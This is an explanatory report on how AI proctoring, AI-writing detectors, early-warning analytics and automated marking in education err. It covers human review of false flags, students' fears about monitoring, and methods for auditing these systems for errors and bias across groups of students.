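Duolingo's figures allow a rough estimate of how many honest people would still have a flag upheld after review. If 100,000 honest people take the exam and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, the software wrongly flags 1,000 of them. Proctors would uphold 500 of these flags under the old guidelines and 290 under the revised ones. Review therefore reduces an honest person's risk from 1 in 100 to between 1 in 200 and 1 in 345.

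The risk would be much less even across nationalities. If all 1,000 false flags fell on one group, proctors would uphold roughly this many:

| Test takers | Old guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 290 |
| Western | 320 | 130 |
| Indian | 600 | 420 |
| Chinese | 820 | 290 |

Suppose another 2,000 people cheat and the software flags 80 per cent of them, or 1,600. Before review, about 62 per cent of flags are correct. If proctors reject correct flags at the rates Duolingo found for real flags, the share of upheld flags that are correct is about 74 per cent under the old guidelines and 83 per cent under the revised ones, so about one in six flags upheld under the revised guidelines is still wrong. Compared with the old guidelines, the revised ones clear 210 more honest people but also 64 more cheats.

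These numbers assume a 1 per cent false positive rate, which is the company's own estimate and which the experiment didn't check. The catch rates come from planted flags, so proctors might uphold more than 290 false flags if those in actual use are harder to reject. The calculation also treats the proctor's decision as final, although an appeal could clear some people later.

It also assumes that a person reviews every flag, but instructors in the university courses left most flags unread. If a university reviewed a random 11 per cent of flags and ignored the rest, its reviewers would wrongly uphold only 32 to 55 flags, but they would also miss most of the cheating.

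Finally, the calculation assumes that one proctor decides each case. Duolingo staff said at an online event that one proctor reviews about 90 per cent of tests and two review about 10 per cent, according to TOEFL Resources, a website about English exams. If two proctors had to agree before upholding a flag, and their errors were independent, the 290 wrongly upheld flags would fall to 84. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, so the real number would be between 84 and 290.

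### What makes review more effective

The best-supported improvement is a rule that reviewers need independent evidence from outside the software before they uphold a flag. Duolingo's revised guidelines came close to this, and the share of fake flags that proctors upheld fell from 50 to 29 per cent. A second AI-text detector provides little independent evidence if it relies on the same features of the writing, but a student's drafts or a recording of someone reading from a phone would provide it. The rule should also specify what reviewers do when they find no such evidence, because they may otherwise assume that they missed something.

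Reviewers can also make a first judgement before they see the software's result. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. A proctor could watch the recording and note anything suspicious before learning whether the software had flagged it, and an instructor could read an essay before opening its AI score. This takes longer than going straight to the flagged moment, so it makes most sense when a flag could lead to a serious penalty. It also works only if the reviewer doesn't already know that every case has a flag, so an institution could mix in some unflagged cases.

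None of these experiments compared reviewers who had more time with reviewers who had less, so the evidence on time is less direct. But people corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort, and 15 seconds is not long enough to assess an exam answer properly. An institution that can't give reviewers enough time for every flag would do better to raise the threshold for flagging, or to drop flags with minor consequences, than to ask for quicker decisions.

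Reviewers need the authority to reject flags, but that authority alone doesn't ensure that they catch the wrong ones. Duolingo's proctors made the final decision on whether someone had broken the rules, yet they upheld half of the fake flags in the first round. The company also retrains proctors whose decisions are unusual, such as those who report too many people for looking away from the screen. Retraining can make decisions more consistent, but a proctor who rejects far more flags than their colleagues may be right. The company could use fake flags to check this before retraining the proctor.

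## How do fears about grades affect students, and what should designers do about them?

Students dislike systems that watch them, and they worry more when a teacher comes to their desk because of a flag than when they only see a hint on their screen. It is less clear how much they fear for their grades in particular, or whether that fear makes them perform worse. Designers can still reduce the risk by showing flags meant for support to the student first, and by keeping those flags from whoever marks the student's work.

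### Three fears with different remedies

Some students fear losing marks over a false accusation. This happened to Orion Newby, who received a zero at Adelphi University. The remedy is a proper review before any penalty.

Other students fear that a teacher who has seen their risk score will mark them down, perhaps without noticing. This could happen even when the flag is correct. A student at risk of failing the year may still write a good essay, which deserves the same mark it would get if another student had written it. More accurate software or more careful review wouldn't solve this problem.

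Monitoring may also make students so anxious that they do worse. A candidate who keeps thinking about where to look has less attention left for the question. This can happen even if the system never flags the candidate and the university never watches the recording.

Most of the research measures general worry, discomfort or negative emotion, so it is often hard to tell which of these fears a student had.

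### A hint or a teacher's visit

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 132 Australian university students six videos of an imagined learning system. Two videos didn't mention sensing. The other four disclosed that AI was either tracking the student's gaze to detect attention or reading their face to detect emotion. The system then either displayed a hint or announced that a teacher would soon come to help. After each video, the students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

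When the videos disclosed sensing, agreement that the system would help with grades fell from 3.50 to 2.66. Worry about the system flagging the student as struggling rose, probably by about 0.55 points. The paper's main comparison reports a larger rise, from 2.70 to 4.00, but the 2.70 is probably a mistake. The paper's separate results for hints and teacher visits average about 3.45, and its overall score for emotional reactions also fits 3.45 but not 2.70.

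The separate results are more informative:

| Average agreement (1–5) | Hint, sensing not mentioned | Teacher, sensing not mentioned | Hint, sensing disclosed | Teacher, sensing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I worry that the system will flag that I am struggling | 2.84 | 4.05 | 3.72 | 4.28 |
| I fear making mistakes | 2.33 | 3.68 | 3.54 | 4.10 |
| I would control my own pace | 3.59 | 2.48 | 2.58 | 1.86 |
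| It could help me get better grades | 3.56 | 3.44 | 2.84 | 2.49 |

Students worried about a teacher's visit even when the video didn't mention sensing. Replacing the hint with a teacher raised their worry by 1.2 points, more than disclosing the sensing did for either type of help. For students' beliefs about grades, the type of help made little difference until the videos disclosed sensing, which lowered the ratings for both the teacher and the hint.

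The videos that didn't mention sensing always came first, so some of the change may reflect tiredness or growing scepticism. The comparison between hints and teachers is more reliable because the researchers randomised the order of the videos within each group.

The students reacted almost identically to gaze tracking and emotion detection, with an average worry of 4.00 for both. A system could therefore comply with the EU's ban on emotion recognition and still make students just as uncomfortable.

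The fall in the grades rating doesn't show that students expected lower marks, because someone who doubts that a system will improve their grades may think it is useless or distracting. In written comments, 78 students mentioned discomfort with monitoring and 25 mentioned embarrassment or judgement by others. One autistic student expected their facial expressions and lack of normal eye contact to attract unnecessary attention.

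### Eye tracking, exams and detectors

Seo, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on learner–instructor interaction in online learning*, interviewed 12 students and 11 instructors about storyboards of possible AI systems. One storyboard showed software that gave instructors an analysis of students' clicks, quiz answers and eye movements. All 12 students said that eye tracking would make them anxious. One was afraid of having "accidentally cheated" in a quiz, although the storyboard presented the system as a way to support students. Another feared that instructors would judge students on unconscious behaviour before dealing with their questions. This is similar to the fear that a risk score will bias a teacher, but only one student raised it.

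Some candidates in a real exam had a similar worry. In *Remote versus on-site proctored exam*, Andreou, Peters and colleagues (2021) studied an admission test for general practice training in Belgium, which 472 people took remotely with proctoring software. Of the 304 who answered a questionnaire afterwards, some said they felt stressed because the software might mistake innocent behaviour for fraud. One described having to remember not to look up or to the side while answering. Others found the software reassuring because someone could step in if they had a technical problem.

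Fear about grades is more explicit in posts about AI-text detectors. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026) used a language model to label 3,789 posts from five Reddit forums. They found negative emotion in 77 per cent of posts about detectors and 63 per cent of the others. The gap was 19 percentage points in student forums and 10 in teacher forums. One student worried that false flags would leave the year "filled with awful grades". Another, whose essay Turnitin had scored as 96 per cent AI, feared it would happen again.

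Only 204 of the posts came from student forums, and only about 65 of those concerned detectors. People are also more likely to post after something has gone wrong. Gaba and De Cristofaro's comparison can't establish their conclusion that detectors cause measurable emotional harm, because a student who has just been accused has a reason both to mention a detector and to be upset.

None of these studies measured how likely students thought a flag was to lower their marks. The Belgian questionnaire came closest. It included a statement that the software had affected the candidate's results, but the researchers combined responses to it with those about nervousness into one measure of distress. The YouGov poll of British students covered wrongful flags for cheating, which could worry students for many reasons besides grades.

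### Why most students accept some analytics

Students are much more positive when the data are ordinary and the stated purpose is support. *Students' views of engagement data analytics* (2023), a survey of 496 British undergraduates by the higher education policy website Wonkhe, found that 80 per cent thought it was a good idea for universities to analyse students' engagement with learning, while 11 per cent thought it was a bad one. If a system flagged them for low engagement, 65 per cent would want an appointment with a personal tutor and just over half would want an email from the support team (students could choose more than one answer).

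Solutionpath, an analytics company, co-commissioned the survey, and the questions told students to assume the goal was to support them. Some of those in favour added the conditions that universities should not use the data to punish students and should explain any consequences for assessment. Their approval therefore doesn't extend to a system that feeds into marks.

The type of data probably explains much of the difference from the Australian experiment. Wonkhe asked about lectures attended, library visits and use of course materials, not about cameras. Karimov, Saarela and colleagues surveyed 108 online learners, mostly in Switzerland and Finland, for *Ethical Considerations and Student Perceptions of Engagement Data in Learning Analytics* and found a similar divide. On a five-point scale, the learners' comfort with having their data on a dashboard averaged 3.88 if only they could see it,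 3.83 if a teacher could and 3.15 if other students could. But about half reported the highest level of concern about software that collects facial expressions.

These learners were almost as comfortable with a teacher seeing their data as with seeing it themselves. The Australian students may therefore have disliked being visited uninvited in front of classmates more than having a teacher know they were struggling.

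### Students who act for the system

Fear can also change the behaviour that the software measures. For *Who is Helping Whom?* (Han, Coghlan and colleagues, 2025), 65 current and recent students in China and Australia completed stories about future classrooms in which AI watches students and advises their teachers. Writing about a fictional character can make it easier to express worries. The stories show what students can imagine doing, but not how many would behave that way, and the researchers acknowledge that words such as "monitoring" in the story opening may have influenced what students wrote.

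One participant compared a teacher's opinion based on an AI prediction to a "verdict before trial". Others feared that a poor prediction would make teachers lose confidence in a student or treat them differently. In one story, a professor has already decided not to raise a student's mark. An AI report that seems to come from an unbiased third party then makes the professor feel more justified and the decision harder to challenge.

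Many of the characters perform for the system. One acts confident when he doesn't understand the lesson, then works through the difficult part at home so the software won't detect his struggle. Another learns to look engaged without paying attention. Some exaggerate their difficulties to get help, and one does badly on purpose so his teachers and parents will let him drop algebra.

If real students behaved like this, the system would miss some of the people it was meant to help. Those most afraid of a flag would have the strongest reason to hide their difficulties, and staff might not notice because these students' data would look fine. Students who pretend to struggle would take up some of the teacher's time, but they would have much less reason to pretend if asking for help were easy.

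Pretending to pay attention could also make it harder to learn. One participant in the 2026 experiment expected to have to force themselves to look attentive, and thought this would be more distracting.

### Are the fears justified?

The fear of a false accusation is reasonable, though the risk depends on who reviews the flag. In the Belgian exam, the software flagged 22 of the 472 remote candidates. All 22 cases involved background noise, and reviewers found no fraud. Human proctors also flagged two candidates for typing too much in a multiple-choice exam, but both were using a search function to find words in the reading text. Candidates were right that innocent behaviour could look suspicious, but here the reviewers recognised it as innocent. In the first round of Duolingo's experiment, by contrast, proctors upheld half of the fake flags.

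To find out whether risk scores affect marks, researchers would need to have teachers mark the same work with different labels. Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy and Updating*, registered a trial with this design. In 298 schools in China, 840 language teachers marked a practice essay and then three more, all written by real pupils. The teachers believed that the last three came from one student at their school. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that this student had scored in the top or bottom quarter of the school on an earlier test, or told them nothing about earlier results. The first essay after the practice one was also either good or poor, based on marks from other teachers who saw no label.

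Comparing teachers who marked the same essay would isolate the effect of the label. The last two essays were the same for everyone and had no further labels, so the researchers could see whether a first impression faded as teachers read more of the student's work. The trial is complete, but its registration contains no results. It mentions earlier studies that found large inaccuracies when teachers relied on labels about a student's previous grades.

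A risk score could therefore plausibly affect marking, but this evidence doesn't show by how much. A past test result also differs from a prediction, which teachers might trust less because it comes from software, or more because it seems to combine everything known about the student. The Greek teachers who distrusted AI still deferred to its harsh marks, so a teacher's scepticism may not protect the student.

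Evidence that anxiety lowers marks is weaker still. The median score in the Belgian exam was 77.7 per cent for remote candidates and 78.1 per cent for the 121 who sat it on site, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.61). But candidates chose where to sit the exam, so those most afraid of the software may have chosen to go on site. Both groups also had human proctors, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without monitoring. The result makes a large average effect unlikely, but a minority of anxious candidates could still have been harmed.

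### Keep flags away from whoever marks the work

A teacher doesn't need a dropout score to mark an essay, so a school can leave risk scores out of the marking software and give them only to support staff. This is an easy precaution against a bias that may turn out to be small, and it doesn't depend on teachers noticing their own bias. Removing students' names from their work would help too, because a teacher might remember a flag from another screen or a staff meeting.

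The main drawback is that teachers lose information they could use to help students. Han, Ma and colleagues suggest giving teachers class-level trends, for example that many students are confused by a topic. A teacher can then explain the topic again without knowing who was confused.

AI-text detection is harder to separate from marking, because the instructor who marks an essay usually sees its detector score. The simplest fix is for the instructor to record a mark for the essay as it stands before opening the detector's report. If the report flagged the essay, someone else would investigate, and the mark would change only if they found misconduct. The instructor could still give evidence about the student's earlier writing, which might show that the flag was wrong.

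Students' views only partly support this separation. Sepp (2025), in *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, asked 187 students at an Australian university who should have access to their learning data, on a scale from 1 (definitely shouldn't) to 4 (definitely should). Instructors averaged about 3.3 and marking staff about 2.6, so students did want markers to have less access. But student support staff also averaged 2.6, so a university that moves flags from instructors to a support office may be moving them to people students trust less with their data. Many instructors also do the marking, and the survey didn't ask about such cases.

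### Tell the student first and let them ask for help

The students' preference for hints over a teacher's visit is the best evidence for notifying students before the teacher. Han, Ma and colleagues propose that the system first tell the student privately that they may be struggling and offer a tip, then ask whether they want the teacher's help. The experiment didn't test this sequence, but the sequence addresses the lack of control and the embarrassment, the two things students disliked most about the teacher's visit.

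The students Seo and colleagues interviewed also liked the idea of private help. All 12 said AI would encourage them to ask more questions, partly because they wouldn't worry about being judged or about interrupting it. But they worried that they could lose marks if the AI gave a wrong answer, and that they would find it hard to complain to the instructor. Hints on graded work should therefore come with a rule that students don't lose marks for following them.

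Information can be stressful even when only the student sees it. When Wonkhe asked students about a personal dashboard with an engagement score, 37 per cent said it was or would be motivating, but 31 per cent said it was or would be stressful. An occasional message about a problem the student can act on is probably better than a constantly visible score.

The main weakness of waiting for students to ask for help is that some never will. Supporters of analytics in the British survey often mentioned students who can't or won't ask. A reasonable compromise for an early warning system is to message the student first, then have a named support worker contact them if the risk is serious and they haven't replied. The student could decline help, but silence wouldn't count as a refusal.

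Flags for self-harm are an exception. An automatic message might be useless or dangerous in an emergency, so a trained person should act at once, even if the student would rather keep the matter private.

A student who could see a cheating detector's score before submitting could rewrite a machine-written essay until the score fell. Giving the report to the student and instructor together after submission prevents this and still leaves the student time to find drafts and notes. The instructor should finish marking before either of them sees the report.

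### Don't use support data for marks or discipline

A student who knows that admitting confusion could lower a participation mark has a good reason to hide it. A rule that support data can't affect marks or misconduct cases would remove that reason, and could make the data more accurate and fairer. It would also meet the main condition students set for their approval in the British survey.

Students may not believe such a rule. The student who worried about accidental cheating was looking at a system meant to support students, and still assumed that its data could end up in a misconduct case. Software that prevents markers and misconduct officers from opening the data, and logs every attempt, is more convincing than a promise in a privacy policy. A university could also let students see who has viewed their file.

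The rule needs an exception for students who want to use the data in their own defence. A log showing three weeks of work on an essay could help a student answer a false accusation. The student should decide whether to release it, and a refusal shouldn't count against them.

### Delete old flags once they have served their purpose

Even a rare error becomes likely over a whole degree. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays and a student writes 40 essays. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

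1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Among 1,000 honest students, about 330 would have at least one false flag by the end of their degree, and about 60 would have two or more.

In practice the errors probably aren't independent. A student whose style resembles machine-written text may set off the detector repeatedly, while most others never do. Fewer students would then have a false flag, but more of them would have several. A second flag from the same detector is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may only repeat the first mistake.

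Participants in the 2025 story study objected to using old data to predict what a student might do later, because students change. Designers could prevent this by deleting a flag when staff dismiss it or when the help it prompted ends. Gaggle already deletes material after 30 days if it finds no threat, so short retention periods are practical.

If an institution deletes the record of a dismissed flag immediately, students may lack evidence they need for an appeal, and the institution can't track how often its software is wrong. It could instead hide the flag from staff immediately, keep the file until the deadline for complaints has passed, and then retain only anonymous totals.

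### Explain what the system records, but don't expect approval

Sepp also tested how a university should tell students about data collection. Each student read one of three notices from a fictional university: a vague statement, a detailed text, or the same details as a label with icons. They rated how sure they were that the university collected each of 18 kinds of data, from 1 (sure it didn't) to 5 (sure it did). The average rating was 3.34 after the vague notice, 4.05 after the detailed text and 3.91 after the label. The difference between the text and the label could be due to chance, so a university doesn't need an elaborate design to inform its students.

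The detailed notices made no significant difference to students' acceptance of data collection or their views on who should have access. The notices could still have succeeded, because their purpose is to let students make an informed judgement, and a student who understands the system may reasonably object to it. In the 2026 experiment, a clear statement about sensing made students dislike a system they had rated fairly well. If a clear notice has that effect, the institution should reconsider the system instead of making the notice vaguer.

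Explanations of automated marking have had similarly limited effects. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports on 155 programming students who used an AI grader for practice. About half first read how it worked and how accurate it was. These students rated its accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the others, but they were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. They had read that the grader was about as accurate as a person, so their higher rating may only mean that they believed what they read.

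General explanations may also leave out what anxious students most need to know. The Belgian candidates had a full briefing with an animated film, but some still worried about what the software would treat as fraud. A useful exam notice would list the events that raise a flag, explain that a noise or a glance isn't an offence by itself, and name the person who reviews flags. Publishing the exact thresholds could help people cheat, but students can understand the process without them.

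Consent matters as well as information. When students in the 2026 experiment compared ethical concerns in pairs, they most often picked lack of choice about the technology, followed by lack of control over private information. The researchers suggest asking for consent at important moments, such as the start of a difficult task, instead of once at enrolment. This would work for optional hints. For a compulsory exam, consent is meaningful only if students who refuse can take the exam another way without disadvantage.

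### Can a reviewer who doesn't grade the student help?

Students want different things from help and from judgement. A student who prefers an automatic hint to a teacher's visit could still reasonably want a person to hear their case, so this preference need not conflict with rules requiring human oversight. In the 2025 stories, participants often wanted teachers to overrule the AI, and one insisted that the AI should never decide a final grade or whether to remove someone from a course.

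Staff can also oversee the system without walking over to the student. They can check a sample of hints afterwards, with names removed, for accuracy and usefulness. Students can usually ignore a wrong hint, but a person needs to examine an accusation before it has any effect, and can do so without the student's classmates or other teachers knowing.

If someone who doesn't grade the student reviewed accusations and serious support flags, the flags wouldn't influence the student's marks. Students might also be more willing to admit that they need help. But this wouldn't make a camera less intrusive, and a stranger may misread behaviour that the student's own teacher would understand. Participants in the story study valued teachers because they know a student's circumstances. The reviewer should therefore be able to ask the teacher factual questions, such as whether the student normally looks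 away while thinking. Ideally, the reviewer would ask after the teacher has submitted the marks.

The British students preferred a personal tutor, but that tutor may also teach or mark them. A university could assign tutors from outside the student's current courses, or have a colleague mark the work of any student whose flags the tutor has seen. It could also ask students whom they want to hear from, since some will prefer a lecturer they already trust.

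A small school with only one teacher for each subject and no support office can still have a history teacher review flags from mathematics, provided that the history teacher doesn't mark the same pupil. If every teacher marks every pupil, two schools could review each other's cheating flags, with names removed and a data protection agreement in place. This wouldn't suit urgent welfare alerts, which need someone who can reach the child quickly.

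Anonymity offers less protection in a small school than in a large institution. A teacher with eight pupils may recognise their writing without a name, and a report that one pupil in the class is struggling is hardly anonymous. It is more dependable for the teacher to mark the work and record the mark before opening the flags. For everyday learning problems, the school could let the software show hints only to the pupil and keep no individual record for staff. If it can't arrange any of this, it should switch off individual flags that aren't essential for safety and rely on teachers asking pupils how they are getting on.

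## How can errors and bias in these systems be found?

To find a system's errors, someone has to know the right answer without relying on the software. That is easy for an essay from 2015, which ChatGPT can't have written, and much harder for one handed in last week. To find bias, an auditor also has to compare the errors across groups of students. Planted-error tests like Duolingo's measure how well reviewers catch false flags, while the methods below mostly test the software.

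### Run old writing through AI-text detectors

Auditors can test an AI-writing detector on texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People wrote almost all of those texts, so nearly every flag is a false positive.

The best-known test of this kind is now mostly of historical interest. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL (an English exam) practice essays from a Chinese education forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

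The likely cause was that many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard each word is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. The average rate of flags fell from 61 to 12 per cent when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose from 5 to 57 per cent when they had it simplify the American essays. ChatGPT had edited both sets, so the flags depended more on vocabulary than on whether an AI had worked on the text.

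The samples were small, the two groups differed in age and task as well as language, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019. People still cite the result as if it described current products. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a blog post by the founder of an education technology company, uses it to argue that detectors now misclassify the writing of Britain's international students more than anyone else's.

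The leading commercial detectors have done better in newer tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested 1,992 human passages from news articles, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. Three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged at most 2.4 per cent of the passages in any genre. An open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 per cent. But the researchers set each detector's threshold to suit the same texts they tested it on, which makes the results look better, and none of the texts were student essays.

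Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used writing much closer to coursework. They had essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, about half from before ChatGPT. These are the ranges across the three application years from 2020 to 2022:

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one false flag |
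|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The same product can therefore have a false positive rate of almost zero or nearly 12 per cent, depending on whether "mixed" counts as a flag and whether the auditor counts essays or people. A university that treats "mixed" results as suspicious can't rely on an error rate that counts only "AI" results.

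Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the false positive rate differed for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. These were applicants to a competitive graduate programme, so the result may not hold for students still learning to write academic English.

The researchers also removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting before running the detectors. This changed the results for 1,015 essays, 2.7 per cent of the total, including 865 that changed from AI to not AI. A school should therefore test a detector on files as its staff would upload them.

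### How much depends on language, genre and product

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested whether three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, were biased against people writing in Czech as a second language. It found no systematic bias. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native pupils' essays. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so, and the errors had the larger effect in Czech, which has complicated word endings.

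Genre affected the rate of false flags far more than whether the writer was a native speaker. The simplest of the three detectors, which the researchers had trained mostly on news and magazine text, wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the non-native essays and 6 per cent of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It also wrongly flagged 80 per cent of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. Testing it only on school essays would not have revealed this problem.

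Comparing a detector's results on two versions of the same document can separate the effect of writing style from the effects of the writer's topic and background. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared results on manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing. On texts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 17 to 8 per cent and raised another's from 25 to 32 per cent. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts, and the test included no commercial detectors.

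The detector that flagged every manuscript would show no bias in a comparison of native and non-native writers, because it would wrongly flag all of them. An audit therefore has to report each group's error rate as well as the difference between groups.

Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, which summarises an analysis in *Nature*, reports that a 2025 study found that GPTZero wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of human essays. That is far above the rates in the admissions essays, and differences in the texts, settings or software version could contribute to the gap. Detectors also perform much worse on short answers, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026).

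Old texts also become less representative over time. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on published research abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 15 per cent of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 9 per cent. Pangram flagged 2 per cent of the recent chemistry abstracts and 27 per cent of the recent theology abstracts.

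A flag rate is a false positive rate only when the auditor knows that none of the texts were written with AI. The newer figures cannot be read this way, because nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI. Theologians may use it more than chemists, the detector may make more mistakes on theology, or both may be true.

### How many clean results are enough?

Companies that sell AI detectors report very low false positive rates for their own products. According to Do, Turnitin put its rate at about 1 per cent when it launched its detector. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a more recent figure of 0.51 per cent for Turnitin and 0.004 per cent, or one academic essay in 25,000, for Pangram, which has an obvious interest in the comparison.

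A low false positive rate can still affect many students. Vanderbilt University calculated that a 1 per cent rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it ran through Turnitin in a year, and it switched the AI detector off. The real number would be lower if some students had used AI, because the calculation counts all 75,000 papers as written without it.

A school can check such claims with a simple calculation called the rule of three. Suppose the true error rate is p and an auditor checks n random cases. The chance of finding no errors is:

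(1 − p)ⁿ

If an auditor checks n random cases and finds no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. For 300 checks, that limit is about 1 per cent. The 306 clean abstracts from 2013–15 therefore support a limit of about 1 per cent, but not a lower one. To support Pangram's claim of 0.004 per cent in the same way, an auditor would need about 75,000 honest essays with no false flags.

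The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Epoch AI, a research group, tested detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any. By the rule of three, their false positive rates would be below about 0.6 per cent. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each, and a detector that wrongly flags one passage by an author may well flag the others. If each author counts as one case, the upper limit is about 3 per cent. The passages were also by well-known writers, not a random sample of students.

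Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the same passages, or 4 per cent. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, so it wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the fiction and about 1 per cent of the blogs and scientific writing. A creative writing department that relied on the average would greatly underestimate how often the tool wrongly flags fiction.

Auditors can measure missed cases by generating AI text themselves. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most 1 per cent of AI passages generated with simple prompts, but between 10 and 18 per cent when the AI imitated a particular author's style. These rates depend on the testers' prompts, and a school doesn't know how its own students prompt a chatbot.

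### Compare flags across groups in real exams

Auditors can't easily build a set of exam recordings with known cheats, so researchers have compared how often proctoring software flags different groups. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined the results for 357 students at an American university. The software was more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for instructor review, and it flagged women with the darkest skin most often.

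A gap like this is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure errors by itself. In principle, one group could have cheated more, had worse webcams or taken the exam in noisier rooms. An auditor could narrow down the causes by having people watch a random sample of recordings without seeing the flags or knowing why those recordings were chosen.

Some flags are easier to audit because they report something a reviewer can see. If the software reports that a student's face is missing, a reviewer can check whether it was there without deciding whether the student cheated. An auditor can then calculate how often the software fails to detect a visible face for students with different skin tones and under different lighting. These rates would have been more useful to Robin Pocornie, the student whose face Proctorio often failed to detect, than an overall count of suspicious sessions.

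Schools can also ask students about false accusations, which may reveal cases that were never officially recorded. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI on an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. The survey can't establish any detector's error rate, because some teenagers who reported a false accusation may have used AI, and accusations can come from a teacher's hunch as well as from software.

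### Compare automated marks with independent human marks

Automated marking is usually checked by comparing it with the marks of a person who assessed the same work without seeing the AI's result. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading AI systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems gave the same degree class as human examiners between 35 and 65 per cent of the time.

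The automated graders tended to score the best essays too low and the weakest too high. They also gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. Checking which features of writing earn higher marks can reveal a source of bias even without data on students' backgrounds, because a system that rewards elaborate English is likely to disadvantage students who write plainly in a second language.

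Human marks contain random errors too, though. Suppose two examiners mark the same essays. Some of the essays the first examiner ranked highest will have been marked too generously by chance, so the second examiner will on average give the top group lower marks and, for the same reason, give the bottom group higher ones. This effect could explain some of the AI systems' apparent failure with the best and worst essays. To test this, an auditor needs a second examiner to mark a sample independently, and can then check whether the AI's marks differ from the first examiner's more than the second examiner's do.

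The same comparison is needed before anyone blames the software for a gap between groups. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (Ndacyayisenga, Kidega and Can, 2026) reviews research on students in medicine and related subjects. It reports that in four studies automated scoring put non-native English speakers 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations lower. That would be a very large bias if human markers had judged the work to be equally good. However, the review gives inconsistent counts of the experimental studies it covers, so its figures may be unreliable.

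The Cambridge researchers suggest that large differences between human and AI marks could show which essays need another look. Comparing the marks could catch mistakes by people as well as software, but it won't catch errors that both make. If a human marker and an AI system both give higher marks for long sentences, their agreement is weak evidence of the essay's quality.

### Wait to see whether a prediction comes true

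Early warning systems are easier to audit in one respect, because a school eventually learns who graduated. Gándara and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, used data from a national survey that followed Americans who were in high school in 2002. They trained models to predict which students would complete a bachelor's degree, then compared the predictions with what had happened:

| Group | Wrongly predicted to fail, among those who succeeded | Wrongly predicted to succeed, among those who did not |
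|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

Whom these errors harm depends on how a college uses the predictions. If it used them to decide whom to admit, it would wrongly reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would more often overlook white and Asian students who needed help. More Black and Hispanic students would get help they didn't need, and perhaps a discouraging label with it.

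No college had acted on these predictions, so the comparison is cleaner than it would be in a working system, where more effective help makes the predictions look less accurate. If a school flags a student as likely to drop out, gives her a tutor and sees her graduate, its records will show a false positive, even though the flag may have been correct and the tutoring may have worked.

A school can reduce this problem by testing a model on past students before using its predictions. Once the system is running, the school can record what help each student received and compare students just above and just below the threshold. When it can't help everyone at once, it could also choose at random whom to help first, which would also show whether the help works.

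### Check some of the students who were not flagged

Most institutions look for errors only among flagged cases, so they know the truth only for the cases someone checked, a problem called partial verification. At Purdue, for example, staff concentrated on the programming students the software ranked highest, so they would have been much less likely to discover cheating further down the list.

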